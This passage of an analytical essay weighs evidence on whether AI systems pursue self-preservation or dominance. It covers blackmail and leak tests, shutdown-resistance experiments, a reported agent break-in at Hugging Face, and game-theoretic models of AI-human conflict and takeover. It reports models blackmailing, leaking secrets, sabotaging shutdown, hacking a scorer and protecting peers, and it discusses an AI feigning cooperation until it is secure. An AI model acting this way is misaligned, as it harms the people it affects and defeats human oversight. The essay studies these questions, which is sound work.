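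Aaronson also rejects the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. He thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and bases this partly on the Second World War. He thinks an AI could master human moral philosophy and never question its order to make paperclips, but that such an AI would not be easy to produce. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent. Byrnes is among those who consider even a 50 percent chance of human survival "deliriously over-optimistic".

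Much of this gap arises because Aaronson reasons from ChatGPT while Byrnes reasons from machines that don't exist yet. Both could be right about the systems they describe, in which case the important question is whether reinforcement learning will turn the first kind of system into the second. A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that developers are using more and more reinforcement learning, and that the result might be a consequentialist with human-like goals because it started from human text. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed box and have to build up science on their own. He argued that something would have to select which new ideas to keep, and that the influence of human text would fade over the centuries until this selection was responsible for everything. Nobody has run an experiment remotely like this.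 *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (Byrnes, 2026), published four months later, still predicts ruthless ASI.

Malleable goals are also less reassuring than Aaronson suggests, because a goal that is easy to change can easily be changed for the worse. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, commenting on the post, agreed that AIs need not pursue a single goal, but added that the risk would be easier to manage if they did stick to the objective people gave them. And a temporary goal can still be strong, just as a taxi driver with no destination of his own may be determined to reach his passenger's.

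### A threat, a conflict, or both

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) shows how little it takes to give a model such a goal. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each played an email agent named Alex at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the emails revealed that an executive named Kyle planned to replace Alex later that day and was having an affair. They also implied that colleagues had failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could overrule him in time, so blackmail looked like the only way to stop him. In another scenario, a rival company asked Alex for confidential defence blueprints.

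Anthropic varied the goal conflict and the threat of replacement separately. To create a conflict, it told the model to serve American interests while the company in the scenario moved towards a "global perspective". In runs without a conflict, the model was given no particular goal, and any replacement shared its priorities. In runs without a threat, emails made clear that the model would not be replaced. The table gives the results for some of the models, out of 100 runs each.

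| Model | Blackmail, with conflict and threat | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaked blueprints, with conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% | 76% |

The last column measures a different act, so it can't show whether a conflict affects a model more than a threat does. But the rows differ so much that no single motive is likely to explain them all. GPT-4.1 behaved almost exactly as an instrumental reasoner would. It usually blackmailed when its successor would pursue a different goal, and almost never when the successor shared its goal. Every model leaked the blueprints in at least some runs, even though doing so could not protect it from replacement, so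 self-preservation was not the only motive.

Claude Opus 4's behaviour is harder to explain as instrumental. A successor with the same priorities would have done Alex's job at least as well, but the model still blackmailed Kyle in 86 percent of runs. Some of the models' written reasoning contained doubts that the successor shared their priorities, which would make resistance instrumentally sensible. In other cases, the reasoning went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive, from bad reasoning about the company's interests, or from suspicion of the set-up, and suspected a mixture.

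Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, in four pairs of opposites, that all conflicted with the plans of the company it worked for in the test. The model leaked the blueprints at least occasionally with every goal. The rate was 84 percent when the goal was individual autonomy and 2 percent when it was to put ethical principles first. Aaronson is right that a model's goals can be malleable, but a sentence in the prompt was often enough to make a model act against its company during a test.

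LawAI, an organisation that studies law and AI, argues that the models' behaviour makes most sense as a response to the incentives that a threat of replacement creates for an agent with goals. It does not claim that the models had true intentions. The incentive explanation fits GPT-4.1 well but does less to explain why another model responded to the threat when the incentive had almost disappeared.

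Unclear instructions do not fully explain the behaviour either. When Anthropic directly told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96 percent to 37 percent. A similar ban on disclosing confidential information reduced leaks from 96 percent to 75 percent. The instructions may not have made clear whether these rules took priority over American interests, but they left little doubt that blackmail was prohibited.

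### Whether researchers scripted the result

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay from April 2026, argues that experiments like these create the behaviour they claim to discover. It cites a July 2025 lecture in which Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server when researchers told it they would replace it. Hinton concluded that chatbots "want to survive like we do". The essay compares his account with transcripts from Apollo Research. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They had also given it an email explaining the coming shutdown and how it might copy itself. The essay describes the chatbot's behaviour as improvised theatre based on a premise written by humans.

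Hinton told Quanta that he had based his remarks on a paragraph in Anthropic's published notes on Claude 4. When the magazine asked whether Claude had a survival instinct, he gave the instrumental argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent able to set its own subgoals will realise it has to survive.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that people don't behave like this. Someone who goes to get a cup of coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources first. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, thinks a system would care about surviving only if it had something like a body, whose parts depend on one another and could fail if the system acted badly. A chatbot's words don't affect whether it continues to exist.

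Mitchell has a good point about resources, but someone fetching coffee might still ask a guard not to lock the door before she gets back. Di Paolo's objection concerns systems that value their own existence for its own sake, while Hinton's argument requires only a goal, such as a robot's goal of delivering coffee.

The essay's criticism is strong against the renewable-energy test, where the researchers told the chatbot to care about one thing above everything else. It is weaker against the version of Anthropic's test in which Claude Opus 4 faced replacement without an assigned goal, because nobody told it to mind being replaced. Hinton's argument doesn't fully explain this version either, because the successor would have achieved whatever Alex was there to achieve.

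Imitation may explain the blackmail better. Boudry points out that the prompt was full of hints towards blackmail, and that sympathetic colleagues wrote about Alex's shutdown as if a friend were about to be executed. A model that continues stories well would probably write a desperate villain at that point. Anthropic had the same concern, writing that putting so much important information side by side might have produced a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model used the affair because stories seldom mention such things for no reason.

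Anthropic ran the blackmail scenario 500 times with Claude Opus 4, asking it to decide whether it was in a test before acting. The model wrote that the situation was real in 21.4 percent of runs, and blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 percent of those. When it wrote that it was in a test, the rate was 6.5 percent. This undermines the idea that models misbehave to give testers what they want, since one might then expect less blackmail when a model believed the situation was real. But it doesn't rule out imitation of fiction, because a character in a thriller also believes that the events are real. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its behaviour.

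Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found better evidence by changing the stories a model had learned. They had considered whether Claude 4's training accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, but concluded that the larger problem was that the chats used in its character training left some situations uncovered. In those situations, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what its pretraining suggested an AI would do next. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that a new name weakened the influence of the trained character.

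The researchers then trained a model on invented stories in which AIs behaved well. The stories were not about blackmail, but misbehaviour in the tests fell. With a large set of such stories, together with documents about Claude's constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent, even though the test still contained the same threat and the same leverage over Kyle. This drop would be expected if imitation caused much of the blackmail, and surprising if the model had simply been calculating how to reach its goal. But the stories may also have taught the model better values, so the result does not prove that it never made such calculations.

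The Next Web (2026) describes imitation as perhaps the simplest explanation: the test resembled a pattern in the training text, and the model completed it. This would explain the blackmail without the mystery of a model having real goals. However, people also pick up ambitions from stories, and we still consider those ambitions real. Boudry and Mitchell both accept that an agent with access to an email account can send the threat, whether it is imitating text or pursuing a goal. Mitchell told Quanta that systems with access to a person's bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing".

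### Unclear instructions and the shutdown tests

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether AI models would resist being shut down. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable of the thirteen models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

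Instructions greatly affected how often the models resisted shutdown. When the prompt told them to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when Palisade told it to comply even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2 percent when the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

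Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models had simply received two conflicting orders and were not trying to survive. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything except an immediate shutdown as a failure.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
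|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No such instruction, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Gemini did not comply in 93 percent of the runs in the top row, but not all of these were sabotage. It often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, as a person might if the office was about to lose power. In some runs of the second version, though, it tried to rename or disable the shutdown file. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each version in which shutdown had clear priority or came after the task.

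These results count against a strong desire to survive. Gemini accepted being wiped and replaced as long as the instructions were clear, and it did not resist once it had submitted its answers. The second result fits LeCun's reply to Russell about the coffee robot. Google DeepMind concluded that the original test showed a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions, and was poor evidence that models pursue aims of their own. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns more generally that conflicting orders can produce behaviour that looks interesting but is caused by the test.

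A reader of the Google DeepMind study thought that instrumental reasoning explained the results better than ambiguity did. In this reader's view, the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but gives more weight to an explicit order. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow instrumental convergence, in which a model resists because shutdown would stop its current task, from general convergence, in which training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The researcher thought the narrow kind, together with obedience to instructions, could account for everything in the test. The reader answered that this was the reasoning to worry about, because a more capable system would notice that it applies to many more tasks.

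The two accounts are more similar than the argument suggests. A clear order works like a large safeguard term in the coffee robot's objective, because it removes the resistance but not the reason for it. The order had to be clear because the model had a task that shutdown would interrupt. A more practical objection is that nobody can write an order in advance for every unwanted shortcut. For example, an instruction about shutdown would not stop a model from reporting its user to the government.

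Small differences in wording also mattered. Palisade tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. Google DeepMind also found Palisade's wording less effective than another instruction, which worked perfectly in its test on Gemini. That instruction comes close to Boudry's proposal that designers make every goal conditional, so that an AI pursues it only while it is running and subject to further orders. Boudry also writes that today's language models are completely indifferent to being shut down. This is true of a chatbot between questions, but not of an agent that renames the shutdown file so that it can finish its maths problems.

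Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and thinks some future ones probably will too. He denies that this is much evidence about situations where an AI's actions would cause a catastrophe. Palisade studied a single task, and no model had to harm anyone to complete it. Thorstad adds that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, one of thirteen models. This slightly understates the problem, since GPT-5 and o3 also resisted nearly every time until told not to. Still, refusing to stop doing maths is very different from letting people die to avoid an interruption.

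Anthropic did build a test of that kind, in which Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. It tested ten models under both a threat and a conflict of goals. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the call in 94 percent of runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never did. Anthropic called the scenario extremely contrived, and all the doubts about scripted stories fully apply to it. The test weakens Thorstad's point about harmless tasks but does not provide the evidence of real danger that he asks for.

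### Newer models

By May 2026, Anthropic had greatly reduced this behaviour in its own models. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate close to zero. However, Anthropic had trained that model on scenarios much like the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which had not been trained on such scenarios. The newer models' behaviour is therefore better evidence of a change in motives, since a model trained on similar scenarios may have learned only how to behave in the test.

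Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to do something unethical, but misbehaviour in similar tests fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's values, it fell to about 3 percent. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. Those conversations never put the AI itself under threat, so the model must have learned something broader than a habit of refusing blackmail.

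These improvements survived later reinforcement learning, and misbehaviour continued to fall. So rewarding results did not make Claude steadily more ruthless, at least in Anthropic's training. Byrnes could answer that the model still got most of its abilities from imitation. The findings also come from a company testing its own models and don't show how other developers' models now behave.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

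The strongest evidence about AIs' pursuit of test scores comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which no researcher planned. It happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported its findings in August. About 1,200 agents took part, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They shared messages on a board nobody had authorised. METR judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked.

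The agents' apparent motive is to score well, rather than to gain power or survive, like that of an exam candidate who breaks into the school office to find out how the examiners award marks. Reinforcement learning could easily produce this motive, since a model's score determines which of its actions training makes more likely. The agents may want a high score for its own sake (a terminal goal) or as a means to something else (an instrumental goal). Learning about the scorer is an obvious step in either case, and METR's judgement does not settle which applies.

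Other explanations fit less well. Stories about hackers may have taught the agents what a break-in looks like, but they don't explain why the agents were so interested in the scorer, and neither would a desire to survive. The agents may have been confused about where the test ended. In Google DeepMind's shutdown test, when Gemini had not been told in advance to allow a shutdown, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle in 33 percent of the runs in which it failed to comply at once. When it had been told, there were fewer such runs, but the share rose to 89 percent. An agent that treats everything it meets as part of the puzzle could attack a real company without recognising that it had left the test. This would fit LeCun's claim that the agents did what people had asked them to do.

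The sceptical argument in Quanta covers this incident only in part. People had supplied some of the script by setting the agents a hacking task, but the script did not include the attack on Hugging Face, a real company. The essay, published three months earlier, concluded that there was no reason to fear that AIs would develop a will to live and trick people to avoid shutdown, unless people told them to. The incident doesn't contradict that conclusion, but it shows that agents can cause harm outside any prepared scenario, for a reason unrelated to a will to live.

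About 500 agents did not join the attack, so the motive was evidently not irresistible. METR's wording is also rightly cautious, because investigators have to infer an agent's motive from its actions and writing, and that writing is open to the same doubts as the reasoning in Anthropic's tests.

### Whether any of the behaviour points to a dominance drive

In the control version of Anthropic's blackmail test, nobody had threatened to replace the AI, Alex, and its goals did not conflict with the company's plans. Alex still knew about the affair of an executive, Kyle, so a model with a dominance drive could have used it to gain power over him. None of the 16 models blackmailed Kyle. Anthropic also notes that models preferred ethical ways of reaching their goals when these were available, whereas a model seeking dominance would probably not wait for ethical options to fail before using coercion.

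Models sometimes protect one another too. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, which proposes a way to organise such findings, describes models that inflated another model's scores or tampered with a shutdown mechanism to keep it running, often without any explicit incentive. An agent that cared about outranking others would have little reason to rescue a potential rival. This behaviour looks more like loyalty than ambition, but it is still worrying because it recalls Carlsmith's concern that AI systems might team up against people. The agents that shared messages before the attack on Hugging Face were also cooperating.

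There may be other motives that nobody has thought to look for. *Why Did My Model Do That?* traced one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to a wish to be consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had made up and presented as the model's own. Without further tests, an observer might easily have mistaken the deception for a bid for power.

A dominance drive could still exist in a weak form, or appear only in situations that resemble human struggles for rank. Pretraining data contains many examples of such struggles, and Claude's behaviour under other names suggests that a model can depart from its trained character. Researchers could test for the drive directly by offering a model the equivalent of a team leader's title without extra pay or authority, and seeing what it would give up to get it. Anthropic, Palisade and Google DeepMind tested how models respond to threats, conflicting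 goals and interruptions, but none of them offered a model rank alone.

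## How a technical contest differs from a dominance contest

If an AI system with no interest in rank came into conflict with people, the conflict would not necessarily be milder than a fight over rank. Animals that fight over rank usually stop when one of them gives way, because the winner then has what it wanted. A rival that wants something else has no particular reason to stop when its opponent gives way.

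| | Dominance contest | Technical contest |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Rank, and the access to food or mates that may come with it | An outcome, such as a kitchen without ants or control of a power station |
| Which signals count | Displays of strength and of submission | Evidence of what the other side can do, which each side may want to hide |
| How it ends | One side yields | One side gets what it wants, one side can no longer continue, or they make a deal |
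| What becomes of the loser | It usually lives on at a lower rank | It depends on whether the loser is useful, in the way, or neither |

Real conflicts can mix technical and dominance contests. When one company tries to buy another, the dispute is mostly about money, but it may also be about which chief executive keeps the title.

### Why contests over rank often end in submission

Biologists explain the restraint of fighting animals with the *hawk-dove game*, in which two animals compete for a prize. An animal playing hawk always fights, while one playing dove leaves if its opponent fights and otherwise shares the prize. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* gives the standard payoffs, where b is the value of the prize and c is the cost of losing a fight. The last column uses invented numbers.

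| Encounter | Average payoff | If b = 4 and c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk against hawk | (b − c)/2 each | −3 each |
| Hawk against dove | b for the hawk, 0 for the dove | 4 and 0 |
| Dove against dove | b/2 each | 2 each |

An animal facing a hawk does better to leave with nothing than to fight and lose 3 on average. An animal facing a dove does better to play hawk and take 4 than to share and get 2. The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which one animal takes the prize and the other yields, and a mixed one in which each animal plays hawk with probability b/c. That probability is 0.4 here, so only 16 percent of encounters turn into fights. If the prize were worth more than the injury, both animals would always fight.

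The basic game assumes that the two animals are equally strong. *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy* uses a version in which the stronger animal is more likely to win. With the numbers above, fighting a determined rival is worthwhile only for an animal with more than about a 71 percent chance of winning. Two rivals who agree about their chances can't both be that confident, so the weaker one does better to leave. Both would benefit from finding out who is stronger without fighting.

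Many animals seem to have dominance contests. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) recounts how the study of such contests developed. Konrad Lorenz thought that animals limited their aggression for the good of the species. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price explained this restraint by its advantage to the individual. They proposed a "retaliator" strategy, in which an animal starts with harmless displays and fights dangerously only if its rival does. Price apparently got the idea from Cold War theories of deterrence between states. Later researchers put more emphasis on displays as a way for rivals to compare strength. Red deer stags, for example, roar at each other, walk side by side and push with their antlers, and the more demanding and dangerous stages are typical of evenly matched rivals.

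Camerlink, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies*, staged two contests for each of 316 pigs, and a substantial proportion of the contests produced a clear winner without a fight. This was most common between unequal pigs in the second contest. *Male cooperation for breeding opportunities contributes to the evolution of multilevel societies* reports 2,194 aggressive acts among bachelor monkeys. About 81 percent were vocal threats, and only about 4 percent were biting, fighting or chasing. The monkeys responded with 2,092 submissive acts, nearly all of them running away.

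Submission makes sense partly because a low-ranking animal can still live and reproduce, and would risk that by fighting on. Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, simulated groups of eight animals that learned from wins and losses whether to fight or submit. The great majority of pairs settled their ranks in their first contest. When reproduction depended less on rank, the animals evolved to drop out of further contests more readily after a defeat.

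Animals stop holding back when the loser would keep nothing. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig also fight dangerously, and their injuries are worse in species where there are fewer females to mate with. *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives* describes a "desperado effect", in which a contestant stops respecting conventions once it has little to gain outside the contest. Fatal fighting between unrelated rivals can evolve when the prize would add more to an animal's reproduction than the rest of its life would.

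Animals don't always compare themselves with their rivals, though. Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, combined 80 results from 36 species. They expected comparison to be most common in species whose fights are costly, since it helps the weaker animal avoid fighting. Instead, they found that animals in those species consistently fought to their own limit, whoever they faced. They suggest that losing is so bad for these animals that they have to fight regardless. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, but it fits the bees.

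### What submission would be worth to an AI

Suppose an AI needed a region's electricity to run its computers. Promising to obey it would not help people, because the AI would still need the electricity.

They could also hand over the electricity. Whether this ended the conflict would depend on how much the AI needed. One power station might be enough for a system with a limited task, but it would only postpone the dispute with a system that had an open-ended goal.

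The AI might instead oppose people because they could stop it, as the coffee robot locked the kitchen door to protect its off switch. A promise to leave the switch alone would help the robot little, since people can break promises, and it would gain more if they removed the switch. In a technical contest, submission matters only as far as it changes what the loser can do or provide.

This means people might be safe because they were useful. In Leimar and McNamara's account of cleaner fish, large predators such as groupers let small fish pick parasites off them and then don't eat the small fish, probably because the predators will need cleaning again. The cleaner's safety depends on the grouper's need for it, not on any display of respect. An AI that relied on people to repair its power stations would have a similar reason to keep them alive, but only until machines could do the repairs.

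A language model might respond to pleading anyway, because it learned from text written by people who respond to it. Developers could try to strengthen this response, which might save lives. But the restraint would come from training, not from the contest itself.

The two kinds of contest also favour different weapons. In many species that contest rank, weapons have evolved from small and dangerous to large and impressive, so that rivals can judge each other by looking. A honeybee queen's sting, by contrast, has evolved to kill. An AI planning to break into a computer network would similarly have no reason to display its methods, since the owners would then fix the weakness. Displays are still useful to a side that wants to prevent a fight, which is why states parade their missiles.

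### The "Game of Dominance"

In 2023, the German novelist Karl von Wendt answered LeCun's post about the apex species by describing a "Game of Dominance", which any agents with differing goals are playing, whether they want to or not. It has no rules, so players may do anything they can, and the winner is the one that gets closest to its goal. A goal here is a ranking of possible states of the world. A bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure a fox away from its chicks may be pursuing a goal, but an animal that flees by a fixed reflex is not.

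Despite its name, this game is a technical contest. The bird wins if the chicks survive, and it doesn't need to outrank the fox. Von Wendt thinks humans became the dominant species because they predict the effects of their actions well enough to trick other animals or build tools to overpower them. A hunter with a gun can beat a tiger even if the tiger is more assertive.

The rule that the winner is whoever gets "closest to its goal" is unclear without a common scale for comparing goals. If a company's AI reaches 90 percent of a sales target and the town next door keeps 80 percent of its parkland, it is hard to say who won, and both may be content. Differing goals therefore don't guarantee a loser, although von Wendt is right that they can produce one even if neither side wishes to dominate.

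Cooperation can be a strategy in this game. Von Wendt suggests that the easiest way for an AI to win may be to hide that it is playing. If it does what people expect, they will give it more resources and let it make more decisions, and it can stop cooperating once it is secure. He thinks this deception may require an AI whose picture of the world includes itself.

In *Domination*, which he presents as an ordinary person's thought experiment, Butterick imagines a similar outcome with much less planning. He expects a dominating AI to rely on people to act in the physical world and to learn, as authoritarian rulers have, that giving people what they like reduces their resistance. He says it might be "brutally stupid" and feel no more about the people it harmed than a tornado feels about houses.

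Many animals cooperate because helping benefits them immediately. Birds in a flock, for example, make one another safer from predators, and they don't have to watch for cheats because a bird that left would only endanger itself. An AI whose goal depended permanently on people would have as little reason to turn on them. But it might behave just like an AI waiting for a chance to do so, so people would need to know what each would gain by ending the cooperation, which depends on how likely it would be to win.

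### Whether the more capable side would win

Von Wendt grants that money, connections, trust and even good looks matter in human conflicts, as well as intelligence. But he argues that AI has advantages people can't match, including speed, memory, access to data, and the ability to copy itself and perhaps improve itself. Copying alone could increase the scale of an attack, since few human criminals could assemble a gang as large as the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face.

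These advantages must be weighed against Zador's point that people would retaliate. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he also suggested that people might build "protector robots", at least as well armed as other robots, solely to stop those robots from killing humans. LeCun added that even the most intelligent machine would be limited by physics and vulnerable to physical attack. Such an attack requires little intelligence, he noted, since a virus can kill a person.

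Retaliation is a deterrent to an AI that people can identify, reach and damage. Large data centres are easy to find and need a lot of electricity. A copy of the AI on a stolen server is harder to find, and if an AI gained influence by being helpful, there might be no attack to retaliate against. The example of the virus also implies that an AI wouldn't have to be a genius to do serious harm, since something with no intelligence can kill a person.

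LeCun's strongest claim was that a machine designed only to neutralise a rogue superintelligence would "win every time" if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. This is a reasonable rule for a fixed task such as chess, where a program built for the game beats a chatbot. But a rogue AI can choose how to attack, so stopping it is not one fixed task. A defender that specialises in blocking computer intrusions may not help if the AI persuades an employee to let it in. A defender prepared for every method would have to understand computers, people, money and machinery, which would make it a general system too. The rogue AI could also use specialised tools of its own.

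Russell called Zador's proposal terrifying and joked that the National Rifle Association would approve. Bengio took him to mean that the defender AIs could be misaligned as well, and would already be armed. LeCun replied that the defenders would be like police with authority only over AI systems. His analogy describes what the designers would intend, so it doesn't answer the worry that the designers might fail.

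LeCun also suggested that people could use powerful AI systems to set the objectives of other powerful systems. He compared this to a training method in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, who helped invent the method, pointed out that the judging network tends to be biased. A system trained against a fixed judge learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so an AI supervisor would have to keep improving along with the system it supervised.

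A different objection is that intelligence gives less control over the physical world than people suppose. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that living things, wars and elections are too complex for anyone to predict by thought alone, and that progress requires experiments, which are slow and often go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design new forms of life. But they also argue that nobody, however clever, can predict what will come out of evolution or AI training, and according to the review, there is no reason to think a superintelligence would be exempt.

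It also rejects chess as a model of conflict. Chess players see the whole board and start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would know much less about its situation and would start with almost nothing, while governments and companies have armies, money and factories. People could also ask other AI systems for help, just as a weak chess player can match a chess program by running a second copy of it. The important comparison is therefore between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best AI.

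The need for experiments would slow an AI that had to work alone and in secret. It would matter less if pharmaceutical companies were already running the AI's experiments, believing they were developing drugs. Starting with few resources would matter less if businesses had put the AI in charge of their warehouses and bank accounts. The second-best AI can help the people it advises only if it is nearly as capable as the best one and is on their side. A more capable AI would have more ways to win, but it would still need time, resources and opponents who failed to respond.

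### A lead large enough to end the contest

These obstacles matter less as the AI's lead grows. An AI with a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, could overcome them all, though it would not necessarily use that advantage.

Bostrom's critics often reply that progress will be gradual and spread across many projects, so no single project will get far enough ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts gradual progress but still thinks there is at least a 30 percent chance that one project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He argues that several times in the last 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI made progress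 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 3 years to 0.3 years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead then.

One project could build up such a lead even if the rest of the world made far more discoveries. In a hypothetical example, nine projects each make 10 discoveries a year, publish half and keep the rest secret, while a tenth makes 12 and publishes none. After three years, the nine have published 135 discoveries, which everyone can use. Each of the nine also has 15 secret ones, for a total of 150. The tenth can use those 135 plus its own 36, for a total of 171. It leads by 21 even though it made about 12 percent of all the discoveries, and its lead grows every year.

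The obvious response is for the other nine to share everything with one another and nothing with the leader. If they had done so from the start, they would have 270 discoveries and the leader would have 36. Kokotajlo doubts such coalitions would be easy to form, because AI research depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. He also says a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. This is true by his definition, but a broad coalition would be much less alarming than a single company or AI that could overrule everyone else.

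The historical comparison has another weakness. A country 30 years ahead of its rivals would have had newer ships, guns and railways as well as the designs for them, while an AI project three months ahead might have only the designs. To turn them into power, it would need factories that also worked 100 times faster, or a form of attack that needed no factories, such as breaking into other people's computers. Kokotajlo says he is not very confident in his argument.

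### Whether rivals would fight at all

Most rivals never fight, and the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, offers one explanation. The model treats war as a lottery that destroys part of the prize, so both sides would do better to divide the prize according to their chances of winning. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this model to AI systems with roughly human levels of power and goals that conflict with people's.

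Suppose an AI and humanity both want a resource worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. All numbers in this example are invented. The AI expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and humans expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better than war for both.

Electricity, land and money are easy to divide in this way, but only one side can have the top rank. A dominance drive could therefore make a peaceful deal harder to reach than it would be between rivals that cared only about resources. However, even rivals with no interest in rank can fail to agree, and Goldstein argues that the usual reasons for failure would be especially strong between humans and AI.

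One reason the two sides might fail to reach a deal is that they disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chance at 0.7, it will want at least 0.6 of the resource. If humans put the AI's chance at only 0.4, they will want at least 0.5 for themselves. These demands add up to 1.1, so no deal can satisfy both. Stags can judge each other's strength by their roars, but people and AI have no comparable signal. As Goldstein points out, a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't reveal a system's chance of winning a war, and there have been no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. He also expects many people to be overconfident because they assume that AI will always be docile.

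Another reason is that the balance of power may change. Suppose the same resource is available in each of four rounds, and whoever wins a war takes it in that round and every later one. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.6 in the first round and 0.95 in the other three.

| What humans do in the first round | What they can expect over all four rounds |
|---|---|
| Fight | 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.5 |
| Keep the peace | At most 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 |

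If humans keep the peace, the most they can get in the first round is the whole resource, worth 1. From the second round onwards, the AI could expect 0.95 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.75 from war, so it would accept no less. That leaves humans at most 0.25 in total over the last three rounds. They do better by attacking at once, while they still have a reasonable chance of winning.

An immediate war leaves both sides worse off than a lasting agreement would. If humans received 0.4 in every round, they would end up with 1.6 and the AI with 2.4, compared with 1.5 and 2.3 from war. But after the first round, the AI would gain by breaking the agreement, and humans know it. They fight because the AI can't credibly promise how it will act once it is stronger. Neither side cares about rank. Humans start the war here, but the AI could also foresee the attack and strike first.

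Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such a shift: AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may help to improve themselves. He says sudden shifts are more dangerous than gradual ones, and the example confirms this. If the AI's chance of winning rises in steps, from 0.6 to 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, humans could receive 0.85, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10 of the resource in the four rounds. Neither side would ever gain by fighting, but humans would still end up with a tenth of the resource.

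An off switch creates the same problem on a smaller scale. An AI that agreed to have one would be weaker in every later dispute, and so would people if they agreed to remove it. Goldstein says such compromises tend to be unusually difficult because the two sides are dividing power itself.

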